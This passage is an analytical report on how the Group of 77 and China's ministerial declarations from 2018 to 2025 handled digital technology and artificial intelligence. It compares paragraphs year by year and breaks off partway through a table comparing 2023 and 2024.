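# Artificial intelligence in the Group of 77 and China's ministerial declarations, 2018 to 2025

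## How the declarations are written, and what they said about technology in 2018 and 2019

The Group of 77 and China ("the Group") is the bloc through which developing countries negotiate jointly at the United Nations on economic and development questions. It was founded on 15 June 1964. It now has 134 members but keeps its original name for its historic significance, according to the Union of International Associations' directory entry *Group of 77 (G-77)*. The entry lists the Group's aims as promoting the collective economic interests of the South, strengthening its joint negotiating capacity at the UN, and encouraging cooperation among developing countries.

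The Group's foreign ministers meet in New York once a year and adopt a long declaration. It is not legally binding, and it states common positions on debt, trade, climate, oceans, migration, sanctions, Palestine, the UN budget and much else. Technology takes up a small part of it. The eight declarations from 2018 to 2025 show what the Group could agree to say about digital technology and, in the later years, about artificial intelligence (AI). The first two do not mention AI.

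### From draft to General Assembly document

One member chairs the Group for a year and acts as its spokesman. The post rotates among Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean, according to the Group's page about itself. Egypt held it in 2018, the State of Palestine in 2019 and Iraq in 2025. Because Palestine is a UN observer and not a member state, the ministers promised in paragraph 214 of the 2018 declaration to make whatever efforts its chairmanship might need. The South Summit, a meeting of heads of state, ranks above the foreign ministers but has met only in 2000, 2005 and 2024, so in practice the Group updates its positions through the annual declaration.

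The chair leads the drafting, and delegations negotiate the text paragraph by paragraph. Senior officials then meet shortly before the ministers do. One speech from the 2025 meeting of senior officials is public and gives a rare view of this stage. Naeem (2026), in *37th Annual Meeting of Senior Officials of the Group of 77*, spoke for the Maldives as joint secretary at its foreign ministry. The speech was posted online in 2026, but the page dates it to 22 September 2025. The Group of 77's schedule gives the same date for the meeting, two days before the ministers met.

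Naeem thanked Iraq for its efforts to reach consensus and then addressed the paragraphs that mattered to the Maldives. Paragraph 146bis concerned the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion on states' climate obligations ("bis" marks a paragraph inserted after the numbering was set). The Maldives wanted to keep it whole but would accept a shorter version rather than lose it. It backed a minor edit to paragraph 295. It dissociated itself from paragraphs 400 and 400bis, on the Chagos Archipelago, because its government was still reviewing its policy on the issue. The Maldives still joined the consensus.

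The Maldives' main regret was the lack of stronger wording on debt relief, debt swaps and the handling of sovereign debt. Naeem conceded that members had not had enough time to discuss the matter, which made it "an issue that the Group does not have a position on". Because the Group adopts declarations by consensus, a subject may be missing because nobody raised it, because members had no time for it, or because they disagreed on it, and the adopted text rarely shows which.

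The declarations sometimes show signs of disagreement. In both 2018 (paragraph 200) and 2019 (paragraph 225), the ministers followed their support for Mauritius on Chagos with a separate paragraph taking note of a concern the Maldives had raised about overlapping maritime zones.

The ministers usually adopt the text in late September, just after the General Assembly's new session begins. According to the Group of 77's *Major Documents*, a dated list of its declarations, the two exceptions since 2018 were 12 November 2020 and 30 November 2021. The chair then asks the Secretary-General by letter to circulate the declaration as an official Assembly document. Egypt's letter of 4 October 2018, which the United Nations (2018) published with the declaration five days later, listed 43 Assembly agenda items under which the text should circulate, including "Information and communications technologies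 for sustainable development".

That list of agenda items suggests that the declaration is meant to give delegates who negotiate Assembly resolutions in the autumn a Group position to cite on each item. Naeem called the drafting a springboard for a common position in the Second Committee, the Assembly's committee for economic and financial questions. The declaration also preserves agreed language, meaning wording that members have already accepted and can reuse without renegotiating it. Naeem counted "important technical updates to the language" on climate, oceans and debt among the year's achievements, which suggests that the delegations themselves measure success by changes in wording.

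The reuse is sometimes visible in the text. Paragraph 194 of the Group of 77's *Ministerial Declaration* (2017), on the Middle East, ends with the note "(G77 2016 MD para 143)". A drafter had evidently copied the paragraph from the previous year's ministerial declaration, recorded its source, and forgotten to delete the note. The same paragraph appears in the 2018 declaration as paragraph 193, without the note.

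### How to compare two years

Much of each declaration is carried over from the previous one, so a quotation from a single year proves little. For example, a sentence about cyberspace in the 2018 declaration also appears in the 2017 text, so it was not a reaction to the events of 2018. A useful comparison matches each paragraph with its counterpart from the year before, even if its number has changed. Paragraph numbers change when drafters rearrange the text, and a move from paragraph 109 to paragraph 194 does not necessarily mean that a subject has lost importance.

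The verbs in the declarations have conventional meanings. "Called upon" means the ministers made a request of someone, and "welcomed" means they approved of something. "Took note of" is neutral in UN usage and commits them to nothing. "Reiterated" and "reaffirmed" mean they had taken the position before.

The paragraphs also differ in whom they ask to act. In paragraph 6 of the 2018 declaration, the ministers called on developed countries to step up support for capacity building, which means helping countries develop their own skills and institutions. In paragraph 109 they addressed "all relevant stakeholders", which gives no particular government responsibility. In paragraph 37 they declared an urgent need for money without saying who should provide it. When the ministers name a forum, such as the General Assembly, a UN agency or a panel of experts, they show where they want the matter handled.

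Word counts are a poor way to compare the declarations across years because the texts have grown so much. The web text nearly doubled, from about 148,000 characters in 2018 to about 280,000 in 2025. A word that appeared ten times in 2018 would have to appear about nineteen times in 2025 to keep the same share of the text. The number of paragraphs also rose, from 214 in 2018 to 239 in 2019 and at least 400 in the draft that the Maldives discussed in 2025.

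Careless editing also distorts counts. Paragraphs 15 and 16 of the 2018 text both report that official development assistance fell by 0.6 per cent in 2017 and call such aid the main channel of international cooperation. Paragraph 12 of the web version also repeats most of a sentence about financial conditions and geopolitical tensions that appears only once in the United Nations version, so two people counting the same declaration could get different totals.

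### The 2018 declaration

The ministers adopted the first of the eight declarations on 27 September 2018. The word "technology" appears often in it, but mostly in connection with the efficient use of water (paragraph 72), clean energy (80), medicines and diagnostics (135) and marine research (153 and 157) rather than computing. Six paragraphs deal with technology in general or with communications.

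Paragraph 36 concerns technology transfer, which means providing equipment, know-how and rights of use to those who lack them. The ministers called it one of the "core priorities" of developing countries. They wanted it to happen faster and on favourable terms, "including on concessional and preferential terms", meaning easier terms than the market offers. This was standing policy, and the same phrase appears in paragraph 10 of the Group of 77 text of 2017. In paragraph 80, on clean energy research, the ministers asked instead for access "on mutually agreed terms", a weaker formula because it leaves the holder of the technology free to refuse.

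In paragraph 37 of the 2018 declaration, the ministers addressed science, technology and innovation, including the UN's Technology Facilitation Mechanism, which still lacked money. Governments created the Mechanism in 2015 under the 2030 Agenda, the UN plan that contains the Sustainable Development Goals, and the Addis Ababa Action Agenda on financing. It has three parts: a task team of UN agencies, an annual forum, and an online platform meant to serve as a gateway to existing initiatives. In 2017 (paragraph 61), the ministers had urgently called for the platform to start work. That call went unmet, so in 2018 they asked for funds for the Mechanism's whole mandate, including the platform.

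The same paragraph contains the only figures on connectivity in the 2018 text. The ministers recalled, without giving a source, that high-speed fixed broadband reached 6 per cent of the population in developing countries in 2016, compared with 24 per cent in developed countries. They warned that limits on the capacity and speed of connections would widen existing inequalities. They were describing the digital divide, the gap in access to connections, devices, skills and data, but did not yet use the term.

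Paragraph 109 is about the Technology Bank, a UN body that serves the least developed countries (the UN's category for its poorest members). The ministers updated its wording as the Bank progressed. In 2017 they welcomed the Bank's establishment and asked for it to be fully working by the end of that year. In 2018 they welcomed the start of its operations and the opening of its headquarters in Gebze, Turkey, and stressed the need to sustain its financing. As with the Mechanism, the concern was funding for an institution that already existed.

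The remaining three paragraphs treat communications technology as a matter of security, sovereignty and rights:

- In paragraph 176 the ministers committed themselves to safeguarding cyberspace and to its use for peaceful purposes only. They described international cooperation as the "only viable option" for securing the benefits of information and communications technologies and preventing their harms.
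- In paragraph 182, within a long sentence on self-determination and sovereignty, they objected to interference in states' internal affairs through such technologies, "in particular social networks".
- In paragraph 129 they condemned racism and discrimination spread through new communications technology, including the internet.

All three paragraphs come from the Group of 77's 2017 text, where they are numbered 176, 183 and 127. The cyberspace paragraph kept the same wording and number in 2018. The paragraphs show what members were still willing to sign in 2018, but not what members were thinking about that year.

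The declaration of the Group of 77 (2018) has 214 paragraphs, none of which contains the terms "artificial intelligence", "digital" or "Fourth Industrial Revolution", a label for the combined economic effect of AI, robotics, biotechnology and connected devices. The 2017 declaration had encouraged mobile banking and "digitized payments" (paragraph 50), but the 2018 declaration omits that paragraph. In 2018 the ministers wanted cheaper access to technology that others already had, money for two UN institutions, and protection from interference through computer networks.

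### What changed in 2019

The ministers met again on 27 September 2019, under Palestine's chairmanship. The United Nations (2019) circulated the result together with a short joint declaration for the Group's fifty-fifth anniversary. Set side by side, the technology paragraphs of the two years look like this:

| Subject | 2018 | 2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of technology transfer | 36 | 60 | None |
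| Technology Facilitation Mechanism and broadband | 37 | 61 | Shorter; figures and online platform removed |
| Technology Bank | 109 | 194 | None |
| Cyberspace | 176 | 168 | None |
| Racism spread online | 129 | 142 | None |
| Interference through social networks | 182 | – | Removed |
| Digital divide | – | 7, 19 | New |
| Digital cooperation and connectivity | – | 19 | New |

Where the table has "none", the texts differ only in punctuation and an occasional small word. By then, the cyberspace paragraph had appeared in three declarations with no change in substance.

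In paragraph 61 of the 2019 declaration, the ministers still found an urgent need to finance the Technology Facilitation Mechanism, again without saying who should do it, but they no longer mentioned its online platform. They also dropped the broadband percentages and the sentence saying that high-speed connections remained largely unavailable. They kept the warning about capacity and speed. In 2018 it had said that slow connections would affect "this development tool", plainly meaning broadband. Without the sentences before it, the nearest thing the phrase can refer to in 2019 is the Mechanism. It is doubtful that anyone intended this, and the phrase looks like a leftover from trimming. The broadband figures were three years old, and dropping them does not show that the ministers thought the gap had closed, since in the same text they mentioned the digital divide for the first time in the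 series.

The clause about social networks probably disappeared in a similar way. In 2018 the ministers set out the principles of sovereignty and non-interference twice, in paragraphs 2 and 182. In 2019 the drafters merged most of this material into paragraphs 2 to 4, keeping non-interference but dropping the reference to social networks. A member may have asked for the deletion, but nothing in either text points to that, and the merging of the paragraphs is enough to explain it.

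One addition was in paragraph 7, on rural poverty, where the ministers listed "bridging the digital divide" among the measures countries should consider in their national plans. That made it a task for developing countries' own governments, alongside investment and basic services.

Paragraph 19 is the first in these declarations to treat digital technology as a subject of its own. It responded to the work of the UN Secretary-General's High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, which had delivered its report, *The Age of Digital Interdependence*, on 10 June 2019. The ministers "welcomed" the establishment of the panel but only "took note of" its report, so they approved of the exercise without endorsing the panel's recommendations. They said digital cooperation could help achieve the Sustainable Development Goals. They also committed themselves to universal digital connectivity as a way for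 developing countries to bridge the digital divide, but set no date, sum or measure for this.

In the last sentence of the paragraph, the ministers recognized that the UN "can play a key role" if it builds up its own capacity on digital issues and responds better to member states' need for technology transfer and capacity building. Technology transfer and capacity building are the Group's oldest and most familiar requests. In paragraph 13 of the same declaration, the ministers asked developed countries for both, along with financing, in words taken almost unchanged from 2018. In paragraph 19 they applied these requests to a new subject and directed them to the UN, worded mildly as something the organization "can" do.

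So the new subject came to the ministers through an existing UN process, and they fitted it to demands they already had. They did not propose rules for digital technology, mention the companies that build it, or ask for a new forum. Paragraph 199, on landlocked countries in Africa, contains the only other addition on connectivity, an even narrower call for more support for infrastructure, including information and communications technologies.

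The 239 paragraphs of the 2019 declaration do not mention AI or the Fourth Industrial Revolution, and the anniversary declaration that the United Nations printed as its second annex does not mention them either. The anniversary declaration refers to technology in one place, where the ministers wrote that inequitable structures in the "trading, financial, monetary and technological systems" had led to the Group's founding and persisted to that day.

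## The declarations of 2020, 2021 and 2022: the pandemic and the digital divide

Because of Covid-19, the Group's ministers held their annual meetings online on 12 November 2020, chaired by Guyana, and on 30 November 2021, chaired by Guinea. They returned to New York on 23 September 2022 for a meeting chaired by Pakistan. The pandemic gave them a new and more urgent argument for internet connections and shared technology, which they set out in a block of paragraphs near the front of each declaration. Artificial intelligence first appears in the series in 2022, as one item in a list.

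### 2020: a new argument for connectivity

Guyana's ambassador sent the 2020 declaration to the Secretary-General on 24 November, and the United Nations (2020) circulated it on 22 December, when the Assembly's autumn negotiations were almost over. The ministers had devoted their debate to the pandemic and the obstacles it posed to the Sustainable Development Goals. In *Statement by H.E. Mr. Hugh Hilton Todd, Minister for Foreign Affairs*, Guyana's foreign minister called for a "deep-dive" into the lessons of the response so far (Todd, 2020).

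In 2019 the ministers had wanted universal connectivity for a long-term reason, that it would help countries reach the Goals. In 2020 they added a short-term reason, the pandemic. They wrote in paragraph 24 that it had underscored humanity's growing reliance on information and communications technologies for work, education, healthcare and business. In paragraph 12 they listed "the expanding digital divide" among the weaknesses it had exposed, along with frail health systems and high debt. A country with poor connections was now less able to keep its schools and offices running in an emergency.

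In paragraph 24, the ministers also "reiterated" the importance of data security and of a stable global supply chain for communications products and services, although neither appears in the technology paragraphs of the 2018 and 2019 declarations.

Paragraph 25 is the longest of the new digital paragraphs. In it, the ministers recognized "substantial digital divides and data inequalities" within and between countries, and noted that many developing countries lacked affordable access to communications technology. They urged member states and "other relevant stakeholders" to use digital technologies to counter the effects of the pandemic, and to act together on digital governance, scientific research, "emerging technologies" and new sources of data. They also wanted stronger statistical systems, led by national statistical offices, that could meet the sudden demand for data in a disaster.

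Two paragraphs of the 2020 declaration concern schools. In paragraph 26 the ministers asked the international community to mobilize resources for countries coping with school closures, including for connectivity and remote learning. In paragraph 27 they asked member states to use distance learning that would help "close the digital divide", while protecting children from abuse online and from unlawful interference with their privacy. The privacy clause is one of the few places where the ministers treated digital technology as a possible source of harm to individuals. Paragraph 17 includes better digital connectivity in a long list of aims for the recovery.

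The phrase "emerging technologies" appears only in paragraph 25. That paragraph is about a gap, but the ministers presented these technologies as an opportunity to pursue and did not name any. The declaration's 259 paragraphs do not contain the terms "artificial intelligence", "Fourth Industrial Revolution" or "frontier technologies".

The ministers were more specific about health technology. They named the rules that limited developing countries' access to medicines, but did not do the same for software, data or computing equipment. In paragraph 16 they said that Covid-19 vaccines should become "global public goods", called for wider sharing of the technology for detecting and treating the disease, and recognized the Covid-19 Technology Access Pool, a scheme for sharing it. In paragraph 182 they called on all parties to remove obstacles to using the flexibilities in TRIPS, the World Trade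 Organization (WTO) agreement on intellectual property. In paragraph 183 they wanted the cost of medical research separated from the price of the resulting products.

### What the ministers carried over from 2019

The drafters put the paragraphs on the pandemic before the older material, most of which they left unchanged. In paragraphs 87 and 88, the ministers repeated their requests for technology transfer and for money for the Technology Facilitation Mechanism. Paragraph 88 also kept the warning about slow broadband that the 2019 edit had garbled. The drafters neither corrected it nor added new figures, although the ministers argued that year that whole societies depended on their connections.

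Other paragraphs were also out of date. Paragraph 54 still refers to the 2017 fall in development aid. In paragraph 215, the ministers welcomed the opening of the Technology Bank's headquarters, as they had in 2018. The paragraphs on cyberspace (188), racism spread online (163), the rural digital divide (34) and communications infrastructure in landlocked African countries (220) also repeat earlier positions.

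Paragraph 66, on tax, also concerns digital policy. Governments were then negotiating how to tax companies that earn money online in countries where they have little physical presence. The ministers wanted a thorough analysis of what the proposals would mean for developing countries, and wanted those countries' voices "prioritized in all tax norms setting processes". The paragraphs on digital cooperation contain no equivalent demand for a say in writing the rules.

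### 2021: additions at the edges

A year later the Group of 77 kept nearly all of this wording. The table gives the paragraph numbers for both years, but omits paragraphs on technology for climate, energy, water and the oceans.

| Subject | 2020 | 2021 | Change in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital divide exposed by the pandemic | 12 | 12 | None |
| Sharing Covid-19 technology | 16 | 16 | Support for patent-waiver talks added |
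| Connectivity in the recovery | 17 | 18 | Lifelong learning added |
| Reliance on communications technology | 24 | 25 | None |
| Digital divides, data, emerging technologies | 25 | 26 | None |
| Remote schooling | 26, 27 | 27, 28 | Indigenous peoples and local communities added |
| Rural digital divide | 34 | 37 | None |
| Technology transfer and capacity building from developed countries | 40, 86 | 43, 96 | None |
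| Digital cooperation | 46 | 49 | New initiatives and organization added |
| Taxing the digital economy | 66 | 73 | Minimum tax noted |
| Science strategies and digital literacy | – | 95 | New |
| Terms of technology transfer | 87 | 97 | None |
| Technology Facilitation Mechanism and broadband | 88 | 98 | Science roadmaps added |
| Racism spread online | 163 | 188 | None |
| Medicines and health technology | 180–183 | 205–208 | None |
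| Cyberspace | 188 | 214 | None |
| Technology Bank | 215 | 250 | None |
| Connectivity and data in landlocked countries | 220, 221 | 255, 256 | None |
| Digital divides in middle-income countries | – | 271 | New |

The most important change was in paragraph 16, where the ministers called for support for the WTO talks on a TRIPS waiver, which would suspend some intellectual property protection for Covid-19 products. They also called for the technology transfer and financing that developing countries would need to make more vaccines and treatments themselves. The reason, given in paragraph 17, was that the World Health Organization aimed to vaccinate 40 per cent of every country's population by the end of 2021 and 70 per cent by the middle of 2022. The ministers wanted 550 million more doses by the end of December to get on track.

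In the new paragraph 95, on skills, the ministers wanted countries to build science, technology and innovation into their national development strategies and to invest more in science, engineering, mathematics and digital literacy education, with equal access for women and girls. They did not ask developed countries to pay for it, although paragraph 96 contains the general request for help with capacity building.

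The ministers noted but did not welcome a statement agreed by 137 jurisdictions, which included a minimum tax rate of 15 per cent for the multinational companies it covered. They repeated their demand for a voice in setting tax rules.

In paragraph 213 of the 2021 declaration, the ministers praised the UN's online courses in international law as a way of keeping the programme going, but recommended a return to classroom teaching as soon as it was safe. They wanted remote access where the alternative was nothing, but did not treat it as an adequate substitute for meeting in person.

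The phrase "emerging technologies" appears again in the 2021 declaration, in paragraph 26, in the same sentence as the year before. The declaration again has no reference to artificial intelligence, the Fourth Industrial Revolution or frontier technologies.

### 2022: artificial intelligence enters the list

The ministers met in person in September 2022, with Pakistan's foreign minister, Bilawal Bhutto Zardari, as chair (United Nations, 2022). The opening pages of their declaration now cover food prices, energy and what the ministers called geopolitical tensions, as well as the pandemic. The opening paragraphs on the pandemic do not include the paragraph on humanity's reliance on communications technology or the reference to an "expanding" digital divide. The paragraph on digital divides and data (17) and the two on schooling (18 and 19) are unchanged from 2021, so paragraph 17 still mentions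 "emerging technologies" as something to promote.

The request on vaccine technology became more cautious. In June the WTO had adopted a decision that relaxed patent rules for Covid-19 vaccines, and the ministers "noted" it in paragraph 14. They still asked for technology transfer and more manufacturing in developing countries, but now "in accordance with WTO rules". The paragraph on vaccines (15) no longer includes the call to support the waiver talks.

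Paragraph 48 was new. In it the Group of 77 listed thirteen "important issues pertaining to digital cooperation":

- an inclusive digital economy, including help for small businesses
- digital capacity building
- access to networks and connectivity
- technology transfer
- investment in digital infrastructure
- data protection
- artificial intelligence
- digital literacy
- combating the criminal use of information technology
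- avoiding fragmentation of the internet
- countering disinformation and misinformation
- fostering e-learning
- shared principles for a digital future

Several items in the list contain a verb that shows what the ministers wanted, such as "combatting", "avoiding", "countering" or "fostering". Artificial intelligence appears without one, between data protection and digital literacy. The ministers agreed that AI belonged on the agenda, but they did not present it as an opportunity, a risk or a gap, and they asked nobody to act on it.

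The ministers "reaffirmed" that these issues "remain" important, which suggests that the list already existed, but none of the declarations from 2018 to 2021 contains it. It may come from a Group statement made elsewhere at the UN. OpenAI released ChatGPT two months after the ministers met, so the list was not a reaction to the public excitement over chatbots.

The declaration's first 73 paragraphs, which include those on the pandemic, digital cooperation and development finance, do not use the terms "Fourth Industrial Revolution" or "frontier technologies". They repeat the older requests on the rural digital divide (paragraph 27), technology transfer and capacity building from developed countries (paragraph 37), and the taxation of the digital economy (paragraph 73).

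Even a bare mention of AI had some value to negotiators, because a delegate who wanted to raise the subject on the Group's behalf could now cite a paragraph. The outcome document of the Group of 77's *G77 Ministerial Conference on "Achieving the SDGs"*, held in New York that December, reaffirmed the annual declarations, including the one from September, as the "primary source" of the Group's agreed positions.

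### The digital cooperation paragraph and the Secretary-General's proposals

The Group first included its paragraph on digital cooperation in 2019, in response to the Secretary-General's High-level Panel. Later versions of the paragraph show how the drafters worked and how slowly the Group responded to the proposals that followed the panel's report.

| Element | 2020 (46) | 2021 (49) | 2022 (47, 48) |
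|---|---|---|---|
| Digital cooperation helps achieve the Goals | Kept from 2019 | Kept | Kept |
| Commitment to universal connectivity | Kept from 2019 | Kept | Kept |
| UN's "key role", technology transfer and capacity building | Kept from 2019 | Kept | Kept |
| High-level Panel and its report | Cut | – | – |
| Multilateral and regional initiatives | – | Added | Kept |
| Digital Cooperation Organization | – | Added | Kept |
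| List of issues, including AI | – | – | Added |
| Secretary-General's Roadmap | – | – | Added |

The Secretary-General, António Guterres, published his *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* in June 2020 to follow up the panel's recommendations, and AI was among its subjects. Five months later the ministers removed the mention of the panel from their paragraph but did not add the Roadmap, and they did not name it in 2021 either. The 2021 declaration uses the word "roadmap" to refer to national science plans (98), financing for the 2030 Agenda (176) and landlocked countries (253).

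In 2021 the ministers added a welcome for the Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body founded in 2020 with headquarters in Riyadh. They also took note of "multilateral and regional initiatives", a phrase broad enough to cover the Roadmap without endorsing it. They had taken note of the panel's report by name in 2019, but did not do the same for the Roadmap until 2022, more than two years after its publication.

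The Global Digital Compact had a similar reception at first. Guterres proposed it in September 2021, in his report *Our Common Agenda*, as an agreement among governments that companies and civil society would help prepare. The ministers' declaration less than three months later does not mention the proposal. The digital cooperation paragraphs of 2022 do not name it either, but the last item in the list, "outlining shared principles for a digital future for all", is almost the same as Guterres's description of the compact's purpose, except that he wanted the digital future to be open, free and secure. He had also listed avoiding the fragmentation of the internet among its possible subjects. The drafters had probably read the proposal and taken what members could accept. Leaving out the three adjectives would have suited a bloc whose members regulate the internet in very different ways, though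 the text contains no explanation for the omission.

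## The declarations of 2023 and 2024: AI and the Global Digital Compact

On 15 and 16 September 2023, Cuba, which chaired the Group that year, hosted a summit in Havana on the role of science, technology and innovation in development. The foreign ministers met in New York on 22 September and adopted a declaration of 344 paragraphs, two of which mention AI. On 27 September 2024, when Uganda was chair, they adopted a declaration of 407 paragraphs, five of which mention AI. That year, for the first time in the series, they asked for money to build AI skills and institutions in developing countries. They also asked for a say in AI governance, meaning the rules, institutions and forums that direct the development and use of AI.

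### From Havana to the 2023 declaration

In paragraph 68 of the 2023 declaration, the ministers of the Group of 77 "welcomed" the political declaration that the leaders had adopted in Havana and said that it highlighted the Group's positions on science, technology and innovation. They approved the whole text but did not summarize it.

In paragraph 70, the ministers called for stronger cooperation on science and technology among developing countries, including "triangular" projects that an outside partner helps to fund or support. They wanted joint research and joint ventures in areas such as food security, pandemic prevention, vaccines and AI, and more resources for research institutions in the South. This was the first time they had proposed action on AI, which in 2022 they had only included in a list. The Havana summit may well have prompted the paragraph, since it deals with the same theme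 and comes just after the passage welcoming the summit, but the ministers did not make that connection themselves. They did not name an institution to run the research or an amount to fund it.

The other mention of AI is in paragraph 52, which repeats the list of digital issues from 2022 unchanged.

In paragraph 53, a more important addition, the ministers named the Global Digital Compact, which they had left out of their digital cooperation paragraphs in 2022. They "looked forward" to its development through an "open, transparent and inclusive intergovernmental process". The word "intergovernmental" matters because the Secretary-General had proposed that companies and civil society help prepare the compact, and the ministers wanted governments to negotiate it. They also wanted a "close correspondence" between the compact and the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN process dating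 from 2003 whose twenty-year review was due in 2025. Governments had already agreed commitments on connectivity and development in that process, and the ministers probably did not want a new agreement to displace them.

The 2024 declaration reflects the Havana summit in a few other ways. In paragraph 137 the ministers welcomed a General Assembly resolution that made 16 September, the day the summit closed, the International Day of Science, Technology and Innovation for the South. In paragraph 87 they recommended that the Perez-Guerrero Trust Fund, which has supported some 400 cooperation projects among developing countries, take the summit's recommendations into account. The paragraph on joint research, now numbered 81, is unchanged.

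### Kampala and the sixtieth anniversary

The Group's heads of state met in Kampala on 21 and 22 January 2024 for the Third South Summit. In their declaration that September, the foreign ministers welcomed the summit's outcome and committed themselves to its "full implementation" (paragraph 3). They also reused wording from the Group of 77's *Third South Summit Outcome Document* (2024). Paragraph 1 of the declaration repeats, almost unchanged, the document's opening sentence about acting "in solidarity and unity" in the Group's anniversary year. Paragraph 45 reuses the leaders' description of the kind of development finance they needed (paragraph 29 of the outcome document).

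The first 40 paragraphs of the Kampala document, which cover political disputes, the 2030 Agenda and finance, do not mention AI. They mention digital divides once, at the end of a long list of global problems in paragraph 22. In paragraph 27 the leaders urged developed countries to provide technology transfer, capacity building and financing, all three of which the ministers had been requesting since 2018.

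One passage on finance nevertheless helps explain what the ministers later wrote about AI. In paragraph 34 the leaders called for a stronger voice for developing countries in "international economic decision-making, norm-setting and global economic governance". They meant in bodies such as the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, where votes depend largely on financial shares. In September the ministers repeated this long-standing demand for finance in paragraph 70(a) and extended it to AI in paragraph 57, where they wrote of participation in "global governance", "decision making" and "norm setting".

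The Group turned sixty in June 2024. The ministers welcomed the commemoration in paragraph 4, and in paragraph 7 they repeated the complaint from the fifty-fifth anniversary declaration of 2019 about inequitable economic and technological systems.

### What the UN had adopted by September 2024

Between the two ministerial meetings, UN member states adopted three texts dealing with AI. On 21 March 2024 the General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, an initiative of the United States on safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. On 1 July it adopted resolution 78/311, an initiative of China on international cooperation in AI capacity building. On 22 September, at the Summit of the Future in New York, member states adopted the Global Digital Compact together with the Pact for the Future. In the compact they committed to an international scientific panel on AI, a global dialogue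 on AI governance, and further UN work on data governance.

In paragraph 57 of the 2024 declaration, the ministers "welcomed" the Chinese resolution, 78/311, by number and title, but they did not mention the American one, 78/265. The Chinese text was closer to the Group's usual requests, since it was entirely about capacity building. Politics may also have played a part. In the same declaration, the ministers condemned the United States embargo on Cuba (paragraph 394) and rejected sanctions on several other members (396 to 401). The Group works by consensus, so a single objection can keep a reference out. The omission does not prove that the Group opposed the American resolution.

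Paragraph 61 of the 2024 declaration, on the Global Digital Compact, is the same as paragraph 53 of the 2023 declaration. As a result, on 27 September 2024 the ministers still "looked forward to the development of" an agreement that member states had adopted five days earlier. They welcomed the Summit of the Future in paragraph 182, but did not name the Pact for the Future, the scientific panel or the dialogue.

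The drafters most likely settled these paragraphs before the summit, and nobody updated them. Even paragraph 182 could have been written in advance, since in paragraph 181 the ministers "welcomed the convening" of a biodiversity conference "held" in Cali from 21 October to 1 November 2024, which had not yet begun. The declaration is therefore poor evidence of what the Group thought of the compact, and a delegate could not cite it as support for the panel or the dialogue.

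### What the ministers asked for on AI

Paragraph 57 is the first in the series devoted to AI. After welcoming the Chinese resolution, the ministers made three points.

The ministers called on the international community to provide open, fair and "non-discriminatory" conditions for development in general and for cooperation on AI. "Non-discriminatory" could be an objection to the export controls on advanced chips that the United States had imposed on China. But the ministers named no country, product or restriction, and members with no stake in that dispute could accept the word as a general principle.

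The ministers then "encouraged" the international community, "in particular developed countries", to increase investment and long-term financial support for AI capacity building, working with developing countries' national initiatives. This is the only AI request in the declaration that singles out developed countries. "Encouraged" is weaker than the "called upon" they used for capacity building in general (paragraph 138). They set no amount or deadline.

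Finally, they emphasized that developing countries' "meaningful participation" in the global governance of AI, "with the United Nations at its center", was fundamentally important. In 2020 they had made a similar demand about tax rules, but not about digital technology. They gave a narrow reason for participating in AI governance, which was that it will "enhance international cooperation on capacity-building". They did not say which decisions they wanted to take part in, or whether the UN should set binding rules, publish guidance or only host discussions.

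The table sets out what the 2024 declaration asks for in each paragraph that mentions AI.

| Paragraph | Request | Asked of | Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | None; AI is one of thirteen important digital issues | – | – |
| 56 | A global framework for data governance and a share in the benefits of data | Nobody named | None |
| 57 | A fair and non-discriminatory environment for AI | International community | None |
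| 57 | Investment and long-term finance for AI capacity building | International community, in particular developed countries | None |
| 57 | Participation in AI decision-making and norm setting | Nobody named | United Nations |
| 60 | Protection of digital public goods, including AI models, from monopolies | Nobody named | None |
| 81 | Joint AI research | Developing countries and their partners | None |

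The ministers did not ask for access to chips or computing power, although training and running large AI models depends on both. They also did not ask for the transfer of AI technology on the "concessional and preferential terms" that they still requested for technology in general (paragraph 136). Technology transfer and AI appear together only as items on the list in paragraph 55. None of these paragraphs discusses accidents, weapons, job losses or other harms from AI. The ministers treated AI as something developing countries lacked the means to use and had too little say over.

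### Data, public infrastructure and monopolies

The 2020 declaration referred to "emerging technologies" without naming any. In paragraph 56 of the 2024 declaration, the ministers gave AI as an example and argued that developing countries need fair governance of data to benefit from it. They called for a global framework that would address the principles for collecting, storing, using and transferring data, including across borders; make national and regional data policies work together; and "distribute the monetary and non-monetary benefits of data with developing countries".

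The third aim resembles a position the Group already held on biodiversity. In paragraph 179 the ministers reaffirmed that countries should share fairly in the benefits from genetic resources and from digital records of genetic sequences. In both cases, the argument is that those who supply a raw material should receive part of what others earn from it. Governments had already negotiated treaties on sharing the benefits from genetic resources, but for data in general the ministers did not say who would pay, how to calculate a country's share, or where to negotiate the framework.

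Paragraphs 58 and 59 are about digital public infrastructure, which means shared systems that governments and companies can build services on, such as those for identification or payments. The ministers agreed that it needs more investment and said that it can use open standards and open-source software. India had promoted the idea during its 2023 presidency of the G20, the forum of large economies, which may be how the idea reached the declaration.

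In paragraph 59 the ministers also recognized the importance of "data free flow" for connecting these systems. This is in tension with paragraph 56, because a government that wants a share of the benefits from its citizens' data may want to control how the data leaves the country. The ministers addressed the tension by calling efforts to connect the systems "voluntary" and by saying that data should flow "while respecting applicable legal frameworks", which leaves room for national restrictions.

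In paragraph 60, the ministers discussed digital public goods, including open-source software, data and AI models that anyone can freely use and adapt. They said such goods let societies direct technology to their own development needs, and that there was an "urgent need" to protect them from "unfair practices and monopolies". This is the closest they came to asking for access to AI systems themselves. It is also a rare reference to the market power of technology companies, although the ministers named no company and asked no particular government to act.

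In paragraph 64, the ministers recalled that the benefits of the digital economy were unevenly distributed. They wanted competition, tax and technology transfer rules that would help developing countries "advance their digital industrialization", that is, build digital industries as well as buy from them. Neither this declaration nor the 2023 one uses the term "Fourth Industrial Revolution".

### What else changed between 2023 and 2024

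The drafters also cut and corrected older paragraphs. The table covers the remaining paragraphs on digital and general technology, but omits those on medicines, climate, energy, water and the oceans.

| Subject | 2023 | 2024 | Change in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity in the pandemic recovery | 17 | – | Removed |
| Digital divides, data and emerging technologies in the pandemic | 18 | – | Removed |
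| Remote schooling and children's privacy | 19, 20 | – | Removed |
| Rural digital divide | 28 | 15 | None |
| Affordable digital solutions | – | 21 | New |
| Support from developed countries | 38 | 24 | None |
| Digital divide in new models of development | – | 44 | New |
| Digital cooperation and universal connectivity | 51 | 54 | None |
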